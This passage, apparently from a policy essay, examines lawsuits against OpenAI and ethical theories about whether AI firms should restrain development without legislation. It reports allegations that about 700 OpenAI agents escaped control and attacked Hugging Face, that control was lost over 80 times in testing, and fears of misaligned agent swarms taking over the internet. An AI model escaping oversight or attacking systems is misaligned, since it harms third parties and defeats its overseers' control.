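Florida sued first, on 1 June, naming both OpenAI and Altman personally. In *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI negligently failed to design ChatGPT safely, test it adequately or warn of its risks, and that people in Florida died as a result. It also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by assuring them that ChatGPT was safe. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, the state claims that OpenAI cut the safety evaluation of its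 GPT-4o model to one week to beat a Google launch. OpenAI has responded publicly that it wants policies for the whole industry and "not just one company", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 28 September Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction against developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Such an order would limit development directly.

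Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and has coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said of federal legislation, "We are not going to hold our breath", according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect, and that it had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

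The eight states also want courts to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models if it can't make sure that such systems will act in line with human values, according to Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). They may struggle to get such an order, because judges normally fit an order to the wrong the claimant has proved, and harmful conversations with teenagers are a weak basis for restricting research on self-improving models.

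California's suit of 16 November comes closer to the central question because it concerns what OpenAI does inside its laboratory. About 700 OpenAI agents allegedly took part in the attack on Hugging Face over two and a half days. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. California alleges unfair and fraudulent business practices and a public nuisance. It argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This argument resembles Hand's comparison of B with PL, but it does not require anyone to put a price on either side.

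The state wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as a single violation, the two named OpenAI entities would together owe only about $400,000. But the count can be much higher, as in a child-safety case against Meta, where a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations and penalties came to $375 million. A judge then ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to remedy a public nuisance.

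In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says California appears to be singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and points to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. After *The T.J. Hooper*, it is no defence that other laboratories are equally careless. OpenAI could better argue that no laboratory yet knows how to prevent such escapes, whereas the tug owner in that case could have bought a working radio. Even then, a court could ask why OpenAI ran the test before it had a way to contain the agents.

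These cases have produced little law so far. In the main ruling, a federal judge in September sent Florida's case back to state court after OpenAI had moved it to federal court, as noted in Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). As of 17 November, no court had decided whether OpenAI broke California law. Private suits raise a more basic dispute. Victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and their families have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argues that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. On 25 November it again asked the court to dismiss the claims.

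Khan reports that several judges have let suits against AI companies go forward, which supports her view that there is no legal vacuum. The best reply for the companies is that these laws are a poor guide to action. Courts apply them to one defendant at a time, mostly after harm has occurred, and a company can't learn from them how long to test one model before training the next. Khan partly agrees. She wants Congress to consider mandatory testing and independent supervision, and she complains that judges have been lenient toward corporate lawbreaking. Her argument refutes the claim that AI companies have no legal duties until Congress acts, but it doesn't refute premise 3 for risks that liability cannot handle.

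### When a company has predicted the harm

A defendant can usually escape liability for a kind of harm that nobody could have foreseen. AI companies have made this defence difficult to use. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also noted that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

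Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the defendant predicted every detail, so a general warning about cyberattacks is relevant. But it doesn't show that OpenAI's engineers knew of a security flaw in this testing environment. Bonta also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs of agents escaping before the attack. If he can prove that, it will matter more than the general warnings in ten years of essays.

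A company that kept quiet would have left a thinner public record, but it would still have faced legal risk. Claimants can obtain internal documents in a lawsuit, and Florida treats OpenAI's alleged failure to warn as a breach in itself. A company that understands a danger and hides it is in a worse legal position than one that publishes it and takes precautions. Publishing a warning becomes legally dangerous when the company then skips the precautions.

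Florida goes further and uses OpenAI's calls for regulation to support its request for an injunction. Stan reports that the state's motion says, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." The argument is stronger as rhetoric than as law, because OpenAI has asked for rules that cover the whole industry, and a court order against OpenAI alone would not bind its rivals.

### Broken promises as deception

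Federal law bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and the FTC enforces the ban. The commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a company advertises that outside experts test every model before release and then releases one untested, it may have broken the law, even if no statute required the test. The FTC has long used this power against companies that ignored their own privacy policies. A first case usually ends in an order, and fines follow if the company breaks the order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order.

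The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the White House accord's public promises as a strength because the FTC could punish a signatory that broke them. Courts might also come to treat the accord as the industry's standard practice, which could affect companies that never signed. But Cato points out that nobody has settled who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", or whether a good audit would protect the company from a lawsuit.

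Private claimants have a similar tool. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of negligent undertaking. Under this doctrine, someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing so carelessly, even if they had no duty to take on the job.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. If Anthropic writes in its RSP that it "will delay" a model, an outsider can check whether it did, but hardly anyone could prove that it failed to "strongly consider" a pause. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer the vaguer wording everywhere. SB 53 creates the same incentive by making a developer's own published limits enforceable.

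It is unclear how much this fear weakens promises. Anthropic gave other reasons for loosening the RSP, and companies also gain customers and staff by making credible commitments. Legislators could reduce the problem by setting minimum contents for every framework, so that a company could not lower its legal exposure by promising nothing.

### What directors may give up for safety

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders, but they still have some room to sacrifice profit for public safety. Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely overturn a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a personal stake. A board that delays a model can argue that a disaster would ruin the company, and a judge is unlikely to second-guess it.

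The directors of an ordinary corporation cannot openly treat shareholders' returns as unimportant. When they sell control of the company for cash, they generally have to seek the best price. They also cannot knowingly break the law for profit. Corporate law sometimes requires directors to attend to safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit to proceed against the directors of a manufacturer whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the company's most important risk. An AI company's board that never asked about dangerous capabilities could face a similar suit.

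Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are public benefit corporations, which gives their directors more discretion than directors of ordinary corporations have. Delaware law requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. They may therefore accept a lower return to protect the public without having to claim that shareholders will profit from it later.

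However, the law does not specify how much weight safety must have. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so a member of the public who fears a catastrophe cannot. The shareholders who sue must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. State attorneys general also oversee OpenAI, because they supervise charities and a nonprofit foundation controls the company. In a letter about its restructuring, OpenAI (2025) assured California Attorney General Rob Bonta that its mission of benefiting all of humanity remained its "North Star", while also describing intense competition from companies focused on private gain.

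The law therefore supports the conclusion that both companies are allowed to restrain themselves. Neither can plausibly say that its shareholders forbid a reasonable delay. But corporate law alone doesn't establish that they are required to restrain themselves.

### Limited liability and share offerings

Limited liability gives shareholders a protection that the public lacks. If a company causes more damage than it can pay for, its shareholders lose only what they invested. The essay in Common Dreams argues that this protection is conditional, because the state grants it on the assumption that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with the harm a company does to others. Nobody can compensate the victims of an existential catastrophe afterwards, so only rules that apply beforehand can meet the condition. The United States has no such system for frontier AI. The essay concludes that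 Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers should not sell shares to the public until Congress has created licensing, independent safety evaluation, liability and financial backing for claims.

The essay asks Congress to temporarily ban such offerings. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share sales, can delay an offering but can't block one on the grounds that the business is dangerous. The essay also asks companies that disclose a risk of catastrophe not to sell shares until a public authority can evaluate that risk or stop deployment. Waiting would be true self-restraint, because the sale is lawful and very profitable.

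One objection is that less careful companies, or China, would race ahead. The essay answers that this is a collective action problem, which governments solve with enforceable agreements. That is a sound argument for legislation, but it doesn't address what a company should do while no agreement exists.

A more serious weakness is that postponing the offering would not have removed the privilege of limited liability, which Anthropic's shareholders already had when the company was private, or made any model safer. The essay's licensing rule would also cover frontier work at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, but they were already listed, so a ban on new offerings would leave them free to raise money in the meantime. Limited liability has never legally depended on adequate regulation of each industry. The essay gives legislators a good reason to add that condition, but companies do no legal wrong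 by using the privilege without it.

Anthropic went public on 19 November, before Congress had acted. It has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it under contracts that it cannot cancel. The essay's most practical warning is that such contracts make any later pause more expensive, which raises the burden of precaution (B in Hand's formula). A company that signs them when it foresees the need to stop has a poor excuse if it later says that stopping costs too much.

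## Theories of how responsibility divides between companies and states

Courts can settle what existing law requires of a company, but premises 2 and 5 raise the moral question of who should prevent harm, and whether that task passes to a company when a government fails to do it. Zingales, in *Friedman’s Principle, 50 years Later*, traces the debate over what companies are for at least to the early 1930s, when Adolf Berle and E. Merrick Dodd argued in the *Harvard Law Review* over whether companies should serve their shareholders or a wider group. Four later theories differ on what a company owes when the state has not acted.

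### Friedman: profit within the rules

In *A Friedman doctrine*, an essay for The New York Times, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) argues that managers work for a company's owners, who generally want to make as much money as they can while following society's basic rules. In his view, a manager who spends more on a social aim than those rules require is spending other people's money, because shareholders pay through lower returns, customers through higher prices, or employees through lower wages.

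Friedman calls it a tax when an executive spends company money on social goals. In a democracy, elected legislatures decide whom to tax and how to spend the money, and an executive chosen by shareholders has no such authority. He also doubts that executives would spend it well, since running a company does not make someone an expert on inflation or poverty. He gives the example of a company that spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or its own interests justify, which is close to the case of AI safety. By the same reasoning, a voluntary pause in training would be a tax on the developer's shareholders and customers.

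Friedman expected readers to object that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He replied that people who argue this way have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and are trying to get what they want by undemocratic means instead.

That reply works best when a government has considered a limit and refused it. It is weaker when the government has delayed or deadlocked, because no majority has rejected the limit. It also assumes that the company wants to spend other people's money on a good cause, but a developer that releases a dangerous model is already exposing strangers to a risk that no legislature voted for either.

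Friedman defended markets by arguing that nobody in them can coerce anyone else and that people who would not benefit can stay out. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a criminal engineered with an AI model's help could not have stayed out. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Friedman called costs to third parties "neighborhood effects" and accepted that they could justify government action. But he did not think companies should correct them on their own initiative, as his pollution example shows.

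The rules that Milton Friedman says companies must follow are broader than statutes and include "ethical custom", which he does not define. Most societies have a custom against endangering strangers for gain, but there is no settled custom about how long to test a model before using it to train the next one. The rules also include the law of negligence, so an AI company has some rules to follow even without a statute on AI.

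Friedman's other condition is honesty. Elrick and Thies point out that the slogan about increasing profits appears verbatim only once in his writings, as the headline of the 1970 article. In the full sentence, from 1962, Friedman requires companies to compete "without deception or fraud". An AI company that meets this condition cannot tell customers that a model is safe when its own tests suggest otherwise, or advertise its signature on the White House accord while planning to skip the audit. But honesty does not limit the danger itself, because a company can describe a risk accurately and then go ahead without deceiving anyone.

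Friedman did not object to owners spending their own money on social aims, and he accepted that some owners set up an organisation for a purpose other than profit, such as a hospital. This matters for Anthropic and for OpenAI's for-profit arm, which are public benefit corporations. People who bought Anthropic's shares in November could have read its stated purpose beforehand, so they have little reason to complain that the company is taxing them if it delays a model for safety. Customers might still pay more or wait longer. Friedman thought such side effects would be minor when the business was a small proprietor without monopoly power, but a company with only a few serious rivals is not in that position.

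On his view, then, these two companies may restrain themselves but are obliged to only as far as law, custom and honesty require, and government inaction does not add to that obligation.

### Heath: no profit from market failures

The philosopher Joseph Heath (not the legal scholar Heath who criticised the June order) also begins with the case for markets but reaches a stricter conclusion. Brennan reviews Heath's 2014 book in *Joseph Heath, Morality, Competition, and the Firm* and calls its market failures approach perhaps the only good general theory of business ethics.

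Heath argues that society lets companies compete so hard for profit because competition, under the right conditions, produces a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which nobody could become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Profit gives companies an incentive to serve their customers. A company that profits by hiding defects or pushing costs onto outsiders collects the reward without providing the benefit that justifies it. *On the Origin, Content, and Relevance of the Market Failures Approach* (Moriarty, 2019) describes Heath's method as asking what the world would have to be like for markets to achieve their purpose.

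In economics, a negative externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in the price. Suppose a company can release a model that would earn it $400 million and give customers $200 million of value beyond what they pay. The model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm to other people, an expected cost of $1 billion. A $100 million safeguard would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 and the expected cost to $100 million.

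| Choice | Company's profit | Customers' gain | Expected cost to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without the safeguard | $400 million | $200 million | $1 billion | –$400 million |
| Release with the safeguard | $300 million | $200 million | $100 million | +$400 million |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company that considers only its own profit skips the safeguard, even though society as a whole would be $800 million better off with it. If a law charged the company for the expected harm, the company would lose $600 million by releasing the model without the safeguard and earn $200 million by releasing it with the safeguard, so it would choose the safeguard purely out of self-interest.

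In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, Heath argues that self-interest alone cannot make markets efficient, and that regulation and self-constraint are both needed. Regulation is often the better tool, but legislators are slow and cannot foresee every way companies might shift costs onto others. Managers therefore have to follow what *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath’s Market Failures Approach* (2019) calls "beyond-compliance norms". Heath's list of these norms includes minimising negative externalities and not opposing regulation that would correct a market failure. Meta's spending against state AI rules is hard to defend under the second of these norms unless the rules were badly designed.

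On this theory, a company has to do more out of conscience when the government doesn't act. If the law makes a company pay for the risks it creates, self-interest leads it to take care. Otherwise, its managers have to take it upon themselves to consider the harm to outsiders.

Heath makes some allowance for competitive pressure. He compares business to sport, where opponents may treat each other in ways that would be wrong elsewhere, and where it is hard for one player to keep a rule that all the others break. If a rival's cheaper, unprotected model cut the careful company's profit in the example from $300 million to $50 million, the company could still afford the safeguard and would have a poor excuse for dropping it. It would have a better excuse if keeping the safeguard meant making a loss and leaving the whole market to the rival. But the outsiders would be in just as much danger, so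 this excuse would make the company less blameworthy without making it acceptable to release the model unprotected.

Critics doubt that the theory can guide companies in real markets. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, objects to deriving managers' duties from perfect competition, which does not exist. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when a market fails one of the conditions for efficiency, meeting more of the others can make the result worse. This might happen when a careful AI developer loses its customers to a reckless one. If efficiency is the goal, the developer needs to predict how rivals will respond before it can know whether to hold back.

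Endörfer and Larue, in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, argue that Heath's approach faces a dilemma in imperfect markets. It asks too much of companies if they must achieve efficiency, and too little if he gives up that goal. They add that even a perfectly competitive market does not rule out serious harm. A model that put thousands of translators out of work, for instance, might be perfectly efficient. This objection matters less for a model that could kill people, because deaths among outsiders are clearly an externality.

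The dilemma is a serious problem for the theory as a complete guide to business, and a smaller one for the judgment that a company should not profit by endangering people who get nothing in return. But that judgment doesn't need a theory of efficient markets, since an ordinary duty not to harm others supports it just as well.

### The UN Guiding Principles: respect whatever the state does

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) give states a duty to protect people from abuses by companies. They give companies a responsibility to respect human rights, which means not infringing those rights and dealing with any harm the companies are involved in. Under the principles, victims should also have access to a remedy.

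According to the commentary on Principle 11, a company's responsibility exists "independently of States' abilities and/or willingness" to meet their own obligations, and does not reduce those obligations. It also goes beyond obeying national law. Delay in Congress therefore neither creates the company's responsibility nor excuses the company from it. On this view premise 5 is unnecessary, because no responsibility has to pass from the state to the company.

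The same separation limits which duties a government can transfer to companies. Under Principle 5, states that privatise services keep their human rights obligations and must supervise the companies that provide them. This reasoning also applies to the White House accord, although the accord is not a privatisation. The federal government still has to protect the public if the companies' own checks fail.

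The United Nations expects companies to carry out due diligence, which means looking for harm they might cause, acting on what they find, tracking the results and reporting them. This covers potential as well as actual harm, and failures to act as well as actions. Companies should judge severity by how grave the harm would be, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could undo it, and they should consult the people who might be harmed. Doing good elsewhere does not make up for failing to respect rights, so a developer could not offset a dangerous release with research on curing diseases. Companies should also keep their lobbying consistent with their human rights commitments.

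Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company that may cause harm should take "the necessary steps to cease or prevent the impact". Companies cannot apply this literally to every remote possibility of harm, because car makers, for example, would then have to close. But the principles set no probability below which a company may go ahead. They are also voluntary and create no new obligations in international law.

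UN and OECD bodies have applied these principles to AI over the past two years. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (May 2025) dealt mainly with organisations that buy or use AI systems for specific tasks, not frontier developers. But the group noted that the state's duty and the company's responsibility apply at every stage of an AI system's life. It also called for discussion of when not to develop or deploy a system, and observed that current legislation sets no absolute limits.

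The OECD (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, goes further in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which covers developers directly. Under the guidance, a company that is not confident it can train a safe model at the planned scale could consider training a smaller or weaker one. If severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, the company should stop developing and deploying the system until it can manage the risk. Companies should not shift their responsibility onto others, but they may tailor precautions to their size and resources and weigh a system's benefits against its risks.

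According to the OECD, all its member countries, including the United States, support the guidance, which came out in February 2026. That same month, the White House opposed Utah's bill on safety plans. The US government has therefore supported the idea that a developer should sometimes stop, while resisting laws that would make developers more careful. An American company can't easily argue that its government wants it to carry on regardless.

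However, the guidance leaves much to the company's judgment. The law firm Freshfields notes that the guidance does not prescribe which AI risks companies should prioritize. In its response, *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the civil society network OECD Watch regrets that the text does not identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment. The word "imminent" is also a problem, because thieves may already have copied the model's weights by the time a catastrophe is imminent.

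In February 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told UN News (2026) that AI companies should assess their effects on human rights when they design, launch and market a product, much as drug companies test medicines before sale. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that his office published a study that June on what states must do across the life of an AI system.

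In an open letter to companies and governments on 14 September, Türk wrote that frontier developers have both the responsibility and the ability to reduce risks immediately (The Tribune, *At a watershed moment for AI*). He wanted them to limit their use of recursive self-improvement at once, as a precaution until safety research was complete (El Balad, *مفوض الأمم المتحدة لحقوق الإنسان يطالب بإجراءات عاجلة لضبط الذكاء الاصطناعي*). But he called self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and insisted that no company should decide alone which risks the world must accept (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026).

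Türk's demands are consistent because he asks companies to limit a danger they are creating and governments to decide how much danger is tolerable. He does not make the opposite argument, that the need for a law is a reason to expect less of companies in the meantime.

In November Türk asked for a binding treaty on companies and human rights. He cited OECD figures showing that about 70 per cent of large companies publicly commit to responsible conduct, but only 10 per cent commit to making good the harm they may do to human rights, according to ABC Color's *Alto comisionado de la ONU reclama que se obligue a empresas* (2026). Making good that harm could be the most expensive part of the principles the UN endorsed fifteen years ago.

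### Political corporate social responsibility: filling in for the state

The business ethicists Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo think companies should do more than avoid harm. In articles published in 2007 and 2011, they argued that globalisation had weakened the old division of labour between companies and governments, because companies operate across borders while national laws mostly apply within them, and some governments cannot or will not protect their own people. They observed that companies were already stepping in to provide health care and education, protect human rights and write rules for whole industries. They called this a political role and wanted companies to accept it openly.

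Companies and environmental groups set up the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993, after governments had failed to agree on a forestry treaty. Its members write standards for logging and certify timber that meets them. *Mapping the Movement*, an account of efforts to hold companies to human rights standards, describes how companies, unions, campaign groups and international institutions have similarly made their own rules where governments had left gaps.

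This theory supports premise 5 most directly, because it holds that when the state leaves a task undone, a company that can do it acquires a new responsibility. For an AI developer, the task might be to write testing standards with its rivals, share its safeguards with them, or pay for an independent institute to examine every developer's models.

Drawing on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Scherer and Palazzo argued that because companies are not elected, a company taking on a public task should justify its decisions in open discussion with the people they affect. The White House accord does badly by this standard because the public has no part in writing the signatories' shared rules. Critics of this view object that discussion is a poor substitute for a vote.

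The theory makes most sense where a state is too weak to act, but the US federal government was able to get two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours. If Congress can regulate and has decided not to, a company that takes over the task is overruling the government rather than filling in for it. The theory is more persuasive internationally, because no legislature can bind developers in both the United States and China. Companies that agree on common tests are therefore doing a job that no single government could do.

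### One model, four answers

The theories differ widely on the model in the earlier example. No AI statute forbids its release, and the company knows the figures.

| Theory | May it release the model without the safeguard? | Must it help reduce the risk from rivals' models? | What does government inaction change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit within the rules | No, if negligence law requires the safeguard | No | It leaves the company freer |
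| Market failures approach | No, though pressure from rivals may be a partial excuse | No, but it must not fight a well-designed rule | The company must correct for the cost itself |
| UN Guiding Principles | No | Generally no, but it should use its influence over business partners linked to harm | Nothing |
| Political responsibility | No | Yes, if governments fail to | It gives the company new tasks |

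Surprisingly, Friedman's theory supports installing the safeguard. He tells managers to obey the law, and that includes the law of negligence. Under Hand's formula, a reasonable company would install the safeguard because it costs $100 million and reduces the expected harm by $900 million. The company might expect to pay far less than that in damages, but Friedman asks managers to follow the rules even when the expected penalty for breaking them is small.

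This agreement depends on having the numbers, and a court judging a real frontier model would not have them. Without them, Friedman's manager could go ahead after honest disclosure. Heath's manager would still have to estimate the risk and act on that estimate. A company following the United Nations principles would have to investigate the danger, consult people it might harm and give great weight to irreversible harm. The theories therefore differ more over what to do when the size of the risk is uncertain than over what to do when there is no statute.

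The theories also differ on the 1 in 10,000 chance that remains after the safeguard. Heath could accept it because the total benefits exceed the total costs, although outsiders still bear an expected cost of $100 million without compensation, which by Pareto's standard leaves them worse off than if the company had released nothing. Under the UN principles, the company should keep trying to reduce the risk, but the principles set no level of risk at which it can stop. In Scherer and Palazzo's view, the company should not decide privately whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

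The theories disagree most about a company's role in public tasks. Suppose the company installs its safeguard and a rival releases a similar model without one. The company could offer the rival its filters for free, or spend $50 million on a public testing institute. Only Scherer and Palazzo would require something of this kind, and they would still need to explain how much one company must contribute when others do not. Friedman would permit it if the owners agreed or if it paid for itself, and the UN would welcome it without requiring it.

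Much of what people call self-restraint can be either harm avoidance or a public task, depending on its purpose. If Anthropic delays a model because it has not yet made that model safe, it is avoiding harm, and it has a duty to do so whether or not Congress acts. If it delays a model it believes to be safe to give governments time to prepare, it is performing a public task. Several theories that otherwise disagree support the first kind of delay. The second depends largely on premise 5, which only political corporate social responsibility supports directly.

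## Whether calling for a rule creates a duty to follow it before it is law

Premise 6, that the company itself says a binding rule is needed, adds to the argument for self-restraint only if a supporter of regulation owes more than an opponent who builds equally dangerous models. Anthropic asks Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days but will itself wait only 14, which many people would call hypocrisy. A rival company that thinks waiting periods are foolish and does not wait at all endangers the public at least as much, and it would be strange if it did nothing wrong simply because it never asked for a law.

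### Rich egalitarians and Sunday drivers

In 2011 the investor Warren Buffett called for higher taxes on the very rich, himself included, and critics told him to write the Treasury a cheque. But one man's cheque would hardly change the federal budget, while a tax on everyone as rich as Buffett would raise a lot of money. A rich person can believe that all rich people should pay more under a common rule without believing that he should pay more alone.

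In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the philosopher G. A. Cohen asked a harder version of the question, about rich people who believe inequality is unjust but keep their money. He gave little weight to the excuse that a gift would be too small to matter, since it could still do a great deal for whoever received it. He took more seriously the point that a tax leaves rich families level with one another, whereas a family that gives alone falls behind its peers. An AI company can likewise argue that it would fall behind its competitors if it waited alone. Cohen found no fully satisfying defence, but he didn't conclude that every rich egalitarian was a hypocrite.

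Environmental philosophers have argued more directly for something like step (e), the claim that the duty is to obey existing law and press for new law. Baylor Johnson's *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* (2003) considers people who share a resource, such as herders on a common pasture. Each herder gains by adding animals, but the combined herds will ruin the grass. A herder who removes some of his animals does not save the pasture, because the others will add more. Johnson concluded that the herder's duty is to work for an agreement that binds them all.

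Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, asked whether it is wrong to drive a fuel-hungry car on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. He considered a series of moral principles and found none that clearly forbids it, largely because the emissions from one drive are neither necessary nor sufficient for any harm from climate change. He still thought it better not to waste fuel, but the duty he recognised was to get governments to act.

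Marion Hourdequin replied in *Climate, Collective Action and Individual Ethical Obligations* (2010) that integrity requires people's personal conduct to be consistent with their political commitments. By that standard, a campaigner who demands limits on emissions but burns as much fuel as the law allows lacks integrity. Hourdequin also objected to treating people as if they made choices in isolation. Drawing on Confucian ethics, she argued that people respond to one another's example, so one person's restraint can help bring about the collective agreement that Johnson wanted.

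Hourdequin's argument does not require people to follow a rule exactly as they propose it. A campaigner for a carbon tax need not calculate what she would owe and send it to the government, but she does need to give some weight to the reason for the tax in her own choices. If Anthropic asked for a 60-day wait and did not wait at all, its stated fear would have no visible effect on its conduct, and Hourdequin's charge would be justified. If it waited 14 days, the dispute would be over whether it had done enough.

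### How much one company owes when others do nothing

Philosophers who write about fairness have tried to say how much each party must do. Taking up the slack means doing more than one's fair share because others have not done theirs. If five AI developers each ought to pay $10 million toward a $50 million public testing institute and three refuse, the other two would take up the slack by paying more than $10 million each.

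In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy argued that a shared duty to do good can't require anyone to sacrifice more than they would if everybody complied. On that principle, the two willing companies owe $10 million each, even if the institute then never opens. In *Taking Up the Slack?* (2011), David Miller likewise denied that justice requires people to cover for those who shirk, though he allowed that there may be humanitarian reasons to do so. Anja Karnein disagreed in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014), arguing that the unfairness is between the contributors, who should not hold it against the people who need help. On her view, if the two willing companies can afford $25 million each, they should pay it and complain to the other three.

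Karnein has the stronger case when lives are at stake. If two children are drowning and one of two adults on the bank walks away, the other can't save one child and go home on the grounds that he has done his half. But her argument becomes very demanding when many people shirk and the task never ends, and a company that uses up its resources covering for everyone will be unable to help next time.

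Murphy's principle also offers what is probably the best philosophical defence of Anthropic's 14 days, because it measures a fair share by its cost. Suppose that if every company had to wait 60 days, slower research would cost Anthropic $5 million a day, or $300 million in total. If Anthropic waited alone, it would also lose $15 million a day as customers moved to rivals, bringing the daily cost to $20 million. On these invented figures, a company that waits alone for 15 days already bears the $300 million sacrifice that it asked the law to impose.

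Anthropic holds the real figures, so outsiders can't check whether the calculation gives this result. The defence also covers only contributions to a shared task. A haulage company that has spent its fair share on road safety still has to fit brakes to its lorries.

### When the conduct itself is dangerous

The comparison with taxes fails for the haulage company because a rich man who keeps his money endangers nobody. A man who campaigns for a lower speed limit outside a school, but drives past it as fast as the current limit allows, could hit a child. If he slows down, the children are safer from his car even if no other driver does the same. He should slow down, and so should a neighbour who opposes the new limit.

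Other rules are useless or harmful until everyone follows them. Someone who wants Britain to drive on the right, for example, should keep driving on the left until the law changes.

Filters against biological weapons and protection for model weights resemble the speed limit because they reduce the danger from a company's own models. A cap on how fast the whole industry advances is more like the tax. The waiting period partly resembles both. It makes the company's own work safer by giving staff time to examine a new model before that model shapes its successor. It also slows the race, but one company can't slow it much alone.

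Sinnott-Armstrong's driver is a poor model for a frontier developer for a similar reason. His afternoon drive can't cause a disaster by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a single swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, one company's system could cause a disaster by itself. That company then can't excuse running an unsafe system by arguing that its contribution to a vast problem is tiny, although this argument may still excuse it from trying to slow the industry on its own.

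### What Amodei has asked for

Amodei published three essays on regulation between June and November 2026, and each went further than the one before. The June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to aircraft. He wrote that Anthropic had asked only for transparency because in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take. Now he wanted outside experts to test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release. He did not yet ask for a slower pace.

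A footnote to the June essay contains an argument for adopting rules before they become law. When Anthropic wrote rigid lists of safety requirements for itself, Amodei reported, measures that mattered little could take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. A company can correct such mistakes in its own policy much more easily than Congress can in a statute. Finding out whether a rule works is therefore a reason for supporters of regulation to try it early, apart from any concern about hypocrisy.

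By September he had changed his mind about the pace of AI progress, because AI was speeding up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought every frontier company should behave as if that incident had happened to it. His plan sorted measures by whose cooperation they needed. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with nearly the same access as employees, regardless of what its rivals did. Limits on the rate of progress would need the cooperation of other companies. They would also need some government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. The last step would need the cooperation of other countries, including China.

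In the same essay Amodei argued that a company's duty goes beyond lobbying. Because passing laws takes time, he wrote, AI companies "can and should voluntarily work together" on standards in the meantime, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. According to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, he also said that slowing down safely would not be easy but that "we" had a duty to humanity to try.

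In November Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop training and internal use as well as releases. In a passage that Stanton quotes, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single defector can endanger the public. This is a good argument for a law, but it doesn't count against self-restraint, and Amodei did not use it that way. He called Anthropic's own measures "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework", which comes close to Hourdequin's position, but he did not say how much of the framework a company should follow on its own.

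### What OpenAI has asked for

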